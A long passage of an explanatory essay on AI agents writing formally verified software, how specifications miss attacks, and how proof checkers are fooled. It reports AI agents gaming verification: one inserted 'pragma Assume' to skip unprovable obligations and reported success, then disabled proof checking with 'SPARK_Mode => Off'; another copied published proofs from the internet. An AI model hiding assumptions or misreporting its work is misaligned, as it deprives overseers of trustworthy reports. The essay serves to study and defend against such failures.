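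AI is also making detailed proofs much cheaper. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write and verify the same 77 textbook algorithms in three languages. In February, Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, with lower success in the tools that require more proof. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services, had resolved all 77 tasks in Lean. The comparison isn't exact, because EasyProver proves or refutes fixed statements and doesn't write the algorithms. But if an agent can write the extra proof steps for a dollar or two, the labor a solver saves is a weaker reason to trust it.

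### Security software written by agents

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports the largest test of these methods on security software. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, had agents write and verify software in SPARK, including cryptography, secure web connections (TLS), virtual private networks (IKEv2), remote login (SSH) and a chat client. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, proved 49,280 proof obligations for 77,700 lines of code. A person wrote one module, a hash map, so the agents' share was about 75,900 lines and 44,241 obligations.

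The agents, first GPT-5.5 and later Claude Opus 4.8, worked in a loop:

1. Write tests from a description or published standard.
2. Write the contracts, then the code with its loop invariants.
3. Compile the program and run the tests.
4. Run GNATprove and work out whether each failure comes from a bug, a missing contract, a weak invariant or the solver's limits.
5. Repair the code or the proof and repeat.

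Philipp gave strategic hints and reviewed the results but wrote no code, contracts or proofs for these modules. The agent used Isabelle to prove two kinds of obligation that were too hard for the solvers. The agents also tested their programs against published test vectors, connected them to established software such as OpenSSH, and ran tools that check whether running time depends on secret data.

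Philipp estimates that supervising an agent took 20 to 40 times less time than verifying similar code by hand, but this rests on one comparison. A junior developer had taken about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to verify FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. Supervising the agent took about six hours, which gives a factor of 40. Including the time spent on reviews and on the agent's instructions lowers the factor to about 20. An expert might have needed much less time than the junior developer. Both versions were only proved free of run-time errors, so the comparison doesn't show how much time agents save on proofs that code computes the right result.

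A proof of *absence of run-time errors* shows that a program never reads or writes outside an array, overflows a number or uses a value before setting it. The second and third obligations for the copying function are of this kind. *Functional correctness* means that the program also computes what its specification requires, as the postcondition does for the copying function. Most of the modules have only the weaker guarantee:

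| Module | Functionally correct | Only free of run-time errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | SHA-2, SHA-3, AES, X25519 | Ed25519 and all post-quantum schemes, including ML-KEM and FrodoKEM |
| Certificate authority | Reading certificates and web requests | Code that handles signatures |
| TLS and chat client | None | All |
| IKEv2 | None | All |
| SSH | None | All |
| Hash map (written by a person) | All | None |

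Proving that code has no run-time errors is valuable because it rules out buffer overflows and similar flaws that attackers often exploit. But it doesn't show that an encryption scheme encrypts correctly or that a login protocol keeps unauthorized users out.

### Defects that survived the proofs

One part of FrodoKEM packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's encoder always put two bits in each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove proved every obligation, and the smallest version passed its test vectors, but the vectors for the larger versions exposed the mistake. FrodoKEM had only a proof of the absence of run-time errors, which doesn't cover how many bits belong in each number, although Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification.

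In SSH, both sides derive their encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order: the shared secret, a hash of the opening exchange, a letter that identifies the key, and a session number. The agent swapped the second and third. Every obligation passed, and the opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The error appeared when the program incorrectly decrypted the first encrypted packet it exchanged with OpenSSH. If the agent had only tested two copies of its program against each other, both would have derived the same wrong keys and the test would have passed.

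Neither mistake obviously helps an attacker, but the same checks could miss a more dangerous one. Suppose the agent's SSH client had accepted any signature from a server. It would run without errors and still connect to a genuine OpenSSH server. Only testing the client against an impostor server, or trying to prove that it rejects bad signatures, would reveal the flaw.

While working on ML-KEM, another post-quantum scheme, the agent also learned to avoid obligations it couldn't prove. It inserted `pragma Assume`, which tells the prover to accept a fact without proof, and reported success. Adding `assume i < dst.Length;` before the write in the copying function would have the same effect. The third obligation would pass without the precondition, but the code could still overflow.

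Philipp found this during review and forbade it in the agent's instructions. The agent then began marking code with `SPARK_Mode => Off`, which excludes it from the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that setting because some code, such as networking code, legitimately needs it. A person therefore still has to check each use.

Other researchers automate much of this checking. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a Lean proof only if it leaves the theorem unchanged, byte for byte, and relies on no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. In *SeVerus*, Silva, Afonso and colleagues (2026) use a separate program to reject changed code, weakened specifications and unproved assumptions. They also had to cut off internet access because GPT-6 Sol had downloaded the original project and copied its proofs in 11 early attempts.

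### What agents can prove now

Agents can now prove almost any small program correct if someone supplies the specification. VeriContest is a set of 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust. When it was published in May 2026, the best model proved only 13.95% of the programs correct in Verus on its first attempt. By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had used Claude Opus 5.5 to prove all 1,007 correct in Lean. The proofs required 1,325 theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 per theorem.

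Much of the model's success came from letting it see its errors and try again. Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Verus on the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It proved 18 of them on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

Results are lower on harder or larger tasks. The table gives the best result from each of several 2026 studies. In DafnyBench (2024), the invariants and other proof hints are removed from existing Dafny programs, and the agent must restore them. LCB-Pro-Dafny (Breen and colleagues) consists of programming-contest problems. AEGIS (Ganguly and colleagues) and *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) use Rust programs translated into Lean, and *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean versions of real software projects.

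| Benchmark | Tool | What the agent writes | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench (June) | Dafny | Proof | 92.7% of 782 |
| LCB-Pro-Dafny (June) | Dafny | Code and proof | 56.4% of 250 |
| SeVerus (November) | Verus | Proof | 52 of 60 |
| VeriContest (October) | Lean | Proof | 1,007 of 1,007 |
| AEGIS (October) | Lean | Proof | 52.7% of 2,000 |
| AutoSpec (November) | Lean | Proof | 73.0% of 159 |
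| Vero (August) | Lean | Code and proof | 27 of 43 |

Models are improving quickly. On AutoSpec, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 73.0% of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 solved 3.8%. But Opus 5.5's rate fell from 89.2% on the smaller programs to 50.0% on the larger ones. AutoSpec also replaces many fixed-size numbers with numbers that never overflow, so some of its proofs would not rule out an attack that depends on overflow.

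AEGIS is harder partly because it keeps fixed-size numbers. EasyProver had 30 minutes to prove each statement. Another AI agent wrote the statements, so some of those EasyProver failed to prove may be false.

Silva and colleagues' results show how agents fail at larger proofs. They took real systems that people had already verified and removed more and more of each proof, so each system, or target, became a series of increasingly hard levels. The first level is missing a single lemma, while the last gives the agent the code and its specification but none of the original supporting lemmas. With a budget of $5 per attempt, GPT-6 Sol solved the last level for 52 of 60 targets, including all those with fewer than 50 levels. The other eight have so many levels that it reliably solved only 35% of the levels across all 60 targets. The longest target covers four programs that manage a shared cluster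 of computers. Its original proof has 655 lemmas, and GPT-6 Sol succeeded only when nearly all of them were still in place.

A high share of proved specifications can also be misleading. On Vero, the best agent, running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The unproved specifications in a project often depended on the same few missing invariants. For security, the unproved part matters most because an attacker can search it for flaws.

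Even a complete proof covers only what the specification mentions. Breen and colleagues ran 127 of their verified solutions to contest problems under the original time and memory limits. None gave a wrong answer, but 83 took too long and six used too much memory. Part of the slowness came from converting Dafny to Python. On a public server, a slow function might let an attacker block other users with a few requests that take a long time to process.

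Some success rates count programs that have almost no specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for generating verified code. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Without its `ensures` line, the copying function would pass even if it copied nothing.

Most of these tasks are tiny compared with real systems. In a version of DafnyBench where the agent must write code, it sees a median of 16 lines of program, according to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026). AutoSpec's larger programs average 289 lines of Rust. The projects behind Vero average about 2,900 lines, but its best agent typically wrote only 65 lines of code, along with more than 1,000 lines of proof. The systems that Silva and colleagues used range from 3,400 to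 94,600 lines, and the Linux kernel has tens of millions.

Philipp's agents wrote far more code than the agents in these benchmarks, but proved less about most of it. A company could combine the two approaches. The function that unpacks archives and the check on its paths take a few dozen lines, so an agent could probably prove them functionally correct if the company wrote them in a suitable language. For the rest of the service, the company could prove only that there are no run-time errors, and use tests and red teams to look for other flaws.

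## Whether the specification rules out the attack

Before an agent can prove the unpacking function correct, someone has to specify what "correct" means. An attack that the specification allows will still work after the proof succeeds.

### Three specifications for the archive function

Let *D* be the contents of the server's disk before the function runs and *D′* the contents afterwards, so that *D*(*p*) is the file at path *p*. The most natural specification is *extraction*, which requires the function to extract every file:

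> for every entry *e* in the archive, *D′*(folder joined with *e*.name) = *e*.contents.

The original four-line function meets this specification, as long as no two entries lead to the same path. An attacker can still replace `/srv/app/settings.py`. The specification even requires the attack to succeed, because it treats `../../app/settings.py` like any other name. A repaired function that refuses the entry would violate the specification, so an agent told to make the proof pass might remove the repair.

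A company worried about attackers might instead require *containment*:

> for every path *p* outside the customer's folder, *D′*(*p*) = *D*(*p*).

This protects both the settings file and customer 420's invoice. But a function that does nothing also satisfies it, so the company still needs to require extraction, but only for archives whose entries all stay inside the folder. Containment also allows attacks that change nothing outside the folder. A small archive that expands to many gigabytes can fill the disk. If the function supports links, an archive can put a link to customer 420's invoice in customer 42's folder, and customer 42 may then be able to download the invoice.

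The company could add limits on memory and time:

> containment holds, and each call uses at most 100 MB of memory and takes at most 10 million steps.

If writing each block of data counts as a step, this also limits how much one archive can write. Ordinary Dafny contracts don't cover time or memory, so the programmer would have to add counters to the program and prove limits on those. An attacker can still fill the disk with thousands of archives that each stay within the limits, so the company also needs a quota that covers all of a customer's uploads. The link attack also still works.

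### Proofs of the wrong statement

Vempaty and colleagues distinguish three ways verification can fail. The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose proof has no connection to the intended specification. Or the proof may use the intended specification, but the specification doesn't capture what the user wanted. As an example of the third, if the task is to return the largest number in a list and the specification accepts any result that is at least zero, a function that always returns 0 will pass.

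To measure the second failure, they checked whether at least one postcondition used a definition from the separate specification file. On three benchmarks, only 1.9% to 2.7% of the programs accepted by the system they reproduced passed this check. A postcondition can be meaningful without using that file, but most of these programs had no postconditions.

The researchers' own system enforces the check, so only the third failure remains. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests, though errors in translation or in the tests may explain some of these failures. The researchers also examined the specifications of 1,316 verified programs from the second set that passed the hidden tests. Only 40.7% of these specifications passed the benchmark's checks, which include testing whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones.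 So the specification was often wrong even when the code seemed right. An agent could later introduce a flaw into such code without making the proof fail.

### How well agents write specifications

*SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a correct specification helps and whether an agent can write one. It used 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue had a known repair and hidden tests. For each issue, AI agents that could see the repair wrote a formal specification, an implementation and a proof in three verification tools. Other agents tried to find mistakes in what they wrote.

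Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to resolve the issues without seeing the repairs or hidden tests:

| What Claude worked from | Issues resolved, by hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| The issue and a formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The issue and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| The issue and a correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

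The ranges cover the three verification tools. For the patches written from the issue alone, an AI auditor looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the known repair, and found them for 26.8% of the 500 issues. That is nearly a third of the passing patches (26.8/85.0), though Ma and colleagues describe it as about a quarter. Some of the differences may be harmless, since the known repair isn't always the only acceptable one.

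A correct formal specification raised the success rate to 95.1% on average. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, and the rest of the specification added roughly four to seven percentage points. Structured English helped just as much on the hidden tests, so most of the benefit seems to have come from a precise description of the task rather than the proof.

Ma and colleagues argue that formal specifications work better than English ones. The success rate stayed at about 94% when they also required a proof against the correct specification, whereas only 80.0% of the issues still counted as resolved after the auditor examined the patches written from English specifications. But the auditor could object to any difference from the known repair, while a proof covers only what is in the specification. For a fair comparison, the auditor would have to examine the proved patches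 too.

Claude gained nothing from writing its own specification. To find out why, the researchers had Claude write only a specification and a small program that satisfied it. Three AI judges, who could see the known repair, voted on five properties of each specification. A specification passed if a majority accepted all five, and 56% passed.

| Property | Question for the judges | Specifications that failed |
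|---|---|---|
| Admissible | Does it cover every input the repaired code should handle? | 3.1% |
| Sound | Does correct code satisfy it? | 13.1% |
| Complete | Does it reject faulty versions of the functions it describes? | 3.9% |
| Sound axioms | Are its assumptions about other functions true? | 1.9% |
| Faithful | Does it cover all the behavior the issue requires? | 42.5% |

The judges could run correct and faulty programs through the verifier and test the assumptions against the real functions. No tool could determine whether a specification was faithful, because that depends on what it should have included. To check that the verdicts were meaningful, the researchers had judges audit the specifications from Claude's attempts to resolve issues, without showing them the patches or test results. The judges rejected 92.3% of the specifications from failed attempts and 50.5% of those from successful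 ones.

One of the failures involved an attack in which any visitor could crash a page built with Django, a web framework, by entering an enormous year in a date form. Claude's specification divided dates into valid and invalid ones and required a fallback result for the invalid ones. Its patch stopped the crash, and the verifier accepted the proof. But the known repair handles enormous numbers separately and returns `0-0-0`, which the form reports as an error, while Claude's patch returned text containing the visitor's number. Both satisfy Claude's specification, which doesn't cover the returned text. The issue, as Ma and colleagues quote it, describes the crash but not the `0-0-0` rule, so a proof could not have supplied that rule.

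The specifications in this study describe the values that functions compute, not changes to files. To prove containment, a company would also need a formal model of the disk.

### Testing a specification

Nobody can prove that a specification matches what people want, but there are several ways to look for mistakes in it.

One way to check a specification is to try it on deliberately broken programs. The original unpacking function, which should fail, fails containment but passes extraction. Ma and colleagues required each of their specifications to reject the unrepaired code. They also made small changes to implementations that were correct, and the verifier rejected about 99% of the altered versions.

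Another check is to add a false statement to a program and confirm that the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof is worthless, or *vacuous*. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a verified financial program from Notional Finance that had a partly vacuous specification and a flaw that allowed double spending.

Tools can also search for broken programs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) looks for a second program that satisfies the same specification but gives a different result. One specification, for a function that counts the rungs a ladder needs, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always returned 0 satisfied it, although the original function returned 462 for a ladder whose only rung was at height 463, with steps of at most 1. In one group of benchmark problems, 70.2% of the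 specifications labeled strong allowed more than one result.

A specification may allow several results on purpose, as containment does by leaving open what happens inside the folder. The company then has to check whether any permitted program would help an attacker. Silva and colleagues describe a verified distributed system, IronFleet, whose specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. Other researchers disabled the code that filters out repeated requests, and the system still passed verification. In a payment system, an attacker might exploit such a change by sending the same request twice.

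Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead of the program. If the proof still succeeds with a stricter specification, the program does something the original specification didn't require, and a person can decide whether the specification should require it. With this and other checks, they found ten specification bugs in six real verified systems.

Another approach is to list examples that the specification must accept or refuse. For the archive function, a short list might be:

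| Archive | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three photographs | The folder contains all three | Accept |
| Three photographs | The folder is empty | Refuse |
| `../../app/settings.py` | The settings file has changed | Refuse |
| `../420/invoice.pdf` | Customer 420's invoice has changed | Refuse |

People can check such a list without understanding the proof. Software can extend it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), for instance, runs altered copies of a correct program and records their wrong answers. *Proofs and Intuitions* (Feng and Sergey, 2026) reports that testing on generated inputs showed 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks to be too weak. But the list above would not reveal that the specification allows links.

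A second party can also interpret the requirements independently. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one model turned clinical-trial rules into a specification, another wrote a program from the same text, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. They matched for 59.3% of the documents when the small model GPT-4.1-mini filled both roles, and for 34.4% when two newer models were used, with GPT-5.6-luna writing the specifications and GPT-5.4-mini writing the programs. Each mismatch gives a reviewer a specific passage to settle. However, the readings must be independent. When both models received the same list of facts extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs passed immediately. In another test, a program passed by calling the specification it was meant to satisfy.

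### Secrets and running time

Suppose the unpacking function refuses `../420/invoice.pdf`, but its error message depends on whether that file exists. No file changes, so containment holds, yet customer 42 can find out which files customer 420 has. Neither message would reveal anything if the function always gave it. The leak appears only when someone compares two runs that are identical except for customer 420's files. Secrecy therefore requires that

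> for every request *x* and any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂, view(*x*, *s*₁) = view(*x*, *s*₂),

where the view is everything the attacker can observe.

An ordinary postcondition relates the input and output of a single run. If it determines the exact response from the request alone, it keeps the secret out of the response. But if it allows either error message, proving that the code satisfies it doesn't rule out the leak. To prove secrecy directly, a verifier can analyze two copies of the program together. Silva and colleagues use a similar method to prove that a specification allows only one result, by calling the function twice with the same input and proving that the outputs match. For secrecy, the two calls would need the same request but different secrets.

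An attacker may be able to observe a program's running time as well as its output. Suppose a login function compares a 16-byte token with the correct one and stops at the first wrong byte. It returns only yes or no, but it takes slightly longer for each correct byte at the start. An attacker who can measure the difference needs at most 256 tries to find each byte, or 4,096 for the whole token, instead of up to 256^16. A proof that the function returns the right answer doesn't rule out this attack, because the usual mathematical model of a program leaves out how long it takes to run.

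Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which secrets never affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. If the view includes those instructions and addresses, a tool can prove this as another property of two runs. Binsec/Rel, one of the tools cited in *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025), can prove it for machine code if it explores every possible path. Otherwise, its result holds only for runs up to a certain length. ctgrind and Timecop check a running program for instructions and addresses that depend on secrets, so they test only the paths that run. *DALC-CT* (2026) also analyzes recorded runs.

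### Who should write the specification

Pant (2026), who leads formal verification teams at Amazon Web Services, proposes in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that "humans own the specification, and machines own the code and proof." *SWE-PROOF* supports giving machines the code and proof, since Claude usually succeeded once it had a correct specification. But it didn't test whether people write better specifications than Claude. Goldweber and colleagues note that verification experts have also made critical mistakes in their specifications.

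One of Pant's examples shows how easily people could misjudge what a proof covers. An AI model translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved, in 32,000 lines, that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The theorem applies only to data smaller than 1 GiB, a limit missing from the plain-English requirement. It also covers only files that the library itself compressed, so it doesn't establish what happens if an attacker uploads a file that no compressor would produce.

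People may find it easier to take responsibility for the security rules than for the whole specification, because the rules can be very short. In Cedar, an access-control language, a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule. A containment rule is about as simple. A company's security team could write such rules from its threat model, and agents could formalize them and search for harmful programs that satisfy them.

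The company should also ask for several drafts of the specification. Using one of the verification tools, Claude wrote specifications for the same 500 issues four times. Its specifications passed the audit every time on 24% of the issues, never on 28%, and some of the time on the rest. A person who compares drafts can notice a requirement that only some of them include. If every draft leaves out a requirement, such as a ban on links to other customers' files, someone who knows what attackers want has to add it.

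## Attacks on what a proof takes for granted

Suppose the company gets the specification right, and an agent proves that the unpacking function meets it. The proof still depends on assumptions about the code around the function, the software that runs it, the translation of the program into logic, and the checker that accepts the proof. An attacker can look for an assumption that is false.

In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) calls the interface between code with machine-checked proofs and code that people trust without them the *verification boundary*. Most of the flaws researchers have found in verified software lie outside that boundary, but AI models have recently become good at finding faults in the proof checkers too.

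### A compression library with a proof

Ten AI agents built lean-zip, the translation of the compression library zlib into Lean that Pant used as an example. Their main theorem is that

> for all data *x* smaller than 1 GiB, decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*.

In a later version of the theorem, which Lean (2026) presented in June, the caller chooses the size limit. Both versions cover only files that the library itself compressed, so a decompressor could return garbage for every other file and still satisfy either one. The later version also doesn't require the decompressor to stop at the limit when an attacker's small file expands to many gigabytes.

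*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how Kiran Gopinathan had a Claude agent attack the library in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn about the proofs and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, with sanitizers to detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files modeled on known zlib vulnerabilities. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It found a crash in lean-zip's archive parser, which had no proofs, and a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on.

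The parser reads the size listed for each entry in a ZIP file and tries to allocate that much memory, without comparing it to the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes crashed the program. The standard `unzip` program compares the two sizes first.

The runtime adds 24 bytes of bookkeeping to every memory request. In 64-bit arithmetic, a request for 2^64 − 1 bytes wrapped around and produced a 23-byte buffer, which the program then overfilled. COBALT's solver checks for this kind of mistake. A ZIP file could trigger it because the parser passed on the size stated in the file without checking it, so one missing check in unproved code made it possible to trigger both bugs. The overflow affected every version of Lean 4 at the time.

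The theorem probably contributed little to the clean result for lean-zip's own code. Lean prevents most memory errors even without proofs, and the unproved parser had none either. The theorem guarantees that decompressing compressed data returns the original, which fuzzers looking for crashes barely test. Measuring what the proofs added would require comparing lean-zip with a similar Lean program that has no proofs.

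### Proofs that the build skipped

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, maintains the libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Kobeissi reports thirteen vulnerabilities in them that formal verification did not catch. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

Another of the nine was in the code that numbers encrypted messages. A number must never repeat under the same key, but hpke-rs kept its count in 32 bits, so after about 4.3 billion messages it silently restarted from zero. With one common cipher, a repeated number lets an attacker forge messages, and with another it lets them read the text. A correctness proof for the cipher can't prevent this, because the code that calls the cipher must avoid repeats.

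The other four flaws were in specifications and proofs. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* explains three of them in detail. (Kobeissi works at Symbolic Software, and "CE Labs" is its name for Cryspen.) One concerns ML-KEM, the post-quantum scheme that Philipp's agents also implemented. ML-KEM shortens numbers to *d* bits and later expands them again with the formula

> decompress(*x*) = (3329*x* + 2^(*d*−1)) / 2^*d*, rounded down.

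Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result to the nearest whole number. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead, which is the right constant for compression, where the divisor is 3,329. For *d* = 4, the specification therefore expands 0 to 104, but the standard requires 0. The two formulas disagree on every input for four of the five values of *d* that Symbolic Software lists. Symbolic Software claims the same for the fifth, *d* = 11, but there the formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0.

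The program used the right formula but its specification did not, so the two did not match. Any completed proof should have exposed the mismatch, but the build settings made the verifier accept that module without checking it.

Cryspen's proofs also included a lemma that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit. By default, the build skipped modules that were slow to verify, including the one containing this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that enabled the full check. Cryspen's status page still listed the module as proved correct. The effect was the same as when Philipp's agent inserted `pragma Assume`, but someone reading only the proof wouldn't have seen that the module was exempt from checking.

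These mistakes are dangerous because a later change could break the code without making any proof fail. Symbolic Software doesn't describe a way to attack users through them.

Cryspen had replied to Kobeissi's first findings before Symbolic Software published these. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) argued that a proof covers only the verified modules and that everything else needs ordinary review and testing. His evidence came from HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. Over nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms. He added that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux.

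Both sides agree that unverified code can contain serious flaws, but they disagree about whether Cryspen made clear which code was verified. Bhargavan wrote that each code repository carefully documents what its developers have proved, while Symbolic Software points to the status page that contradicted the build. Symbolic Software also objects that the reply left out four of the six vulnerabilities known at the time, including the repeating message numbers.

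In the default build, the verifier never checked libcrux's faulty modules, so in one sense the bugs weren't in "verified code". But a customer who relied on the status page would have thought the modules were verified, and needs to know what the verifier ran. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, and reports that the two projects differ in how well they document the scope of their proofs and whether they run the proofs automatically.

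Even a proof that runs may be about a slightly different program from the one being verified. To verify libcrux, Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate Rust into F*, a language for proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five insecure cryptographic programs that compile, pass functional tests and go through hax without warnings. Some exploit places where the translation changes the program's meaning. Others use operations that the proof library specifies too loosely, or add unproved assumptions. An agent that writes both the code and its annotations could introduce similar flaws by accident, and ordinary tests wouldn't reveal them.

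### Earlier attacks on verified systems

DARPA tested verified software against professional attackers in its HACMS program, in which researchers used formal methods to rebuild the software of several vehicles. The threat model assumed that attackers had complete knowledge of the design and source code but no physical access, and that the hardware worked correctly (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*).

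The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. For example, it could take over a small quadcopter in flight. Sixteen months into the program, the researchers had given the quadcopter about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They had proved that the software was memory safe and that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent another six weeks on it and couldn't break in.

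In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified Linux system that ran a camera application. They separated it from the critical software with seL4, a small operating system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Then they gave the red team administrator access to the Linux partition. In six weeks, the red team could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. When it attacked the quadcopter in midair, it destroyed only the camera application.

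These exercises don't isolate the effect of the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, and the researchers also added a real-time operating system and rewrote much of its code in a safer language. A failed six-week attack is limited evidence about what an attacker could do with years to work. But the second exercise shows the value of choosing which code to prove. The researchers assumed that attackers would control the unproved code, and concentrated their proof on the part that confined it. In the archive service, a similar barrier around the unpacking program could limit what an attacker gains from a flaw like the overflow in Lean's runtime.

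Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three verified systems that keep copies of data on several servers. They read the code, compared the systems with one another, and fuzzed the network and disk operations. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 |
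| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

In one system, the connecting code separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't handle those characters safely in a client's data, so a client could hide extra commands inside one request. Another bug crashed a server when a replica more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up. The function that crashed came from verified code, but the proof didn't cover how much memory it used. Two of the bugs in the verification tools could have made them accept incorrect programs.

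The absence of protocol bugs is good evidence for the proofs, because the researchers searched for such bugs and they are common even in mature unverified systems. However, the sample was only three systems, all research prototypes. The connecting code, specifications and scripts typically came to only a few hundred lines, few enough to test heavily. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for these parts that automatically detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

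Compilers show the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool that found 325 bugs in C compilers by generating random programs. CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, had bugs in its unverified front end and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Csmith had found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, though it found some in the middle stages of every other compiler it tested.

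### Checkers that accept false proofs

A *soundness bug* is a fault in a proof checker that makes it accept a false statement. A single false statement is enough to prove anything. If 0 = 1, then multiplying both sides by *n* gives 0 = *n*, so all numbers are equal, and the checker would accept a proof that a 17-byte copy fits in a 16-byte buffer.

On July 22, 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a false theorem. The bug didn't affect *comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest.

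Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. But the disproof was false, and on July 28 Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug.

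Leo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the cause in a postmortem excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain nested data types. Nanoda checked that part, but the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

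Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, concluded that rechecking with an independent tool had not been enough against this flaw. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each checker, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. Both are right about this case, because a second checker makes an attack harder, but an attacker can search for a bug in each and combine them. This kernel bug made such a combination possible, according to Lean's notes on the fix.

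Suppose each of two checkers has a usable bug on 20% of days, the bugs are independent, and an attacker can always combine them. The attacker could then fool both checkers on 4% of days, or about 15 days a year, compared with 73 days for a single checker. But an attacker who can choose when to submit a proof only needs to wait for one of those 15 days. Users who keep old versions are even easier to attack, because bugs fixed in newer versions still work against them.

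The developers kept finding bugs. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on August 10, list five soundness fixes, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without another checker. Lean 4.33.1, released on August 21, fixed more problems in the kernel and runtime. In September, Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more flaws that allowed a false proof, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models. The table shows how other checks fared against these three and the two from July.

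| Bug in Lean | Checks that would have stopped it | Checks that failed or had the same bug |
|---|---|---|
| July, hostile program running beside the kernel | Comparator | None reported |
| July, false Collatz disproof | Up-to-date nanoda | Comparator on its own, week-old nanoda, lean4lean |
| September, faulty reuse of earlier results | Nanoda | None reported |
| September, missing check on a type | Probably lean4lean | Nanoda |
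| September, memory error in the runtime | Checkers not built on Lean's runtime | None reported |

Lean4lean, a third checker, had the Collatz bug because its developers copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel. A separate program therefore isn't always an independent check. Neither nanoda nor lean4lean alone would have stopped every false proof in the table, but up-to-date versions of both, used with comparator, probably would have.

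Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the Lean bug, "This is going to keep happening." Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions Isabelle and many others, and people using Claude have found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

These bugs are very unlikely to affect someone who writes an honest proof by hand. All three September bugs, for instance, require a deliberately constructed input. But a company that rewards an agent for getting proofs accepted can't assume the agent is honest. Philipp's agent hid an assumption when it couldn't finish a proof, and a more capable one might find a soundness bug instead.

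### A false proof with a sound kernel

In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean accepted it even though Lean's kernel worked correctly.

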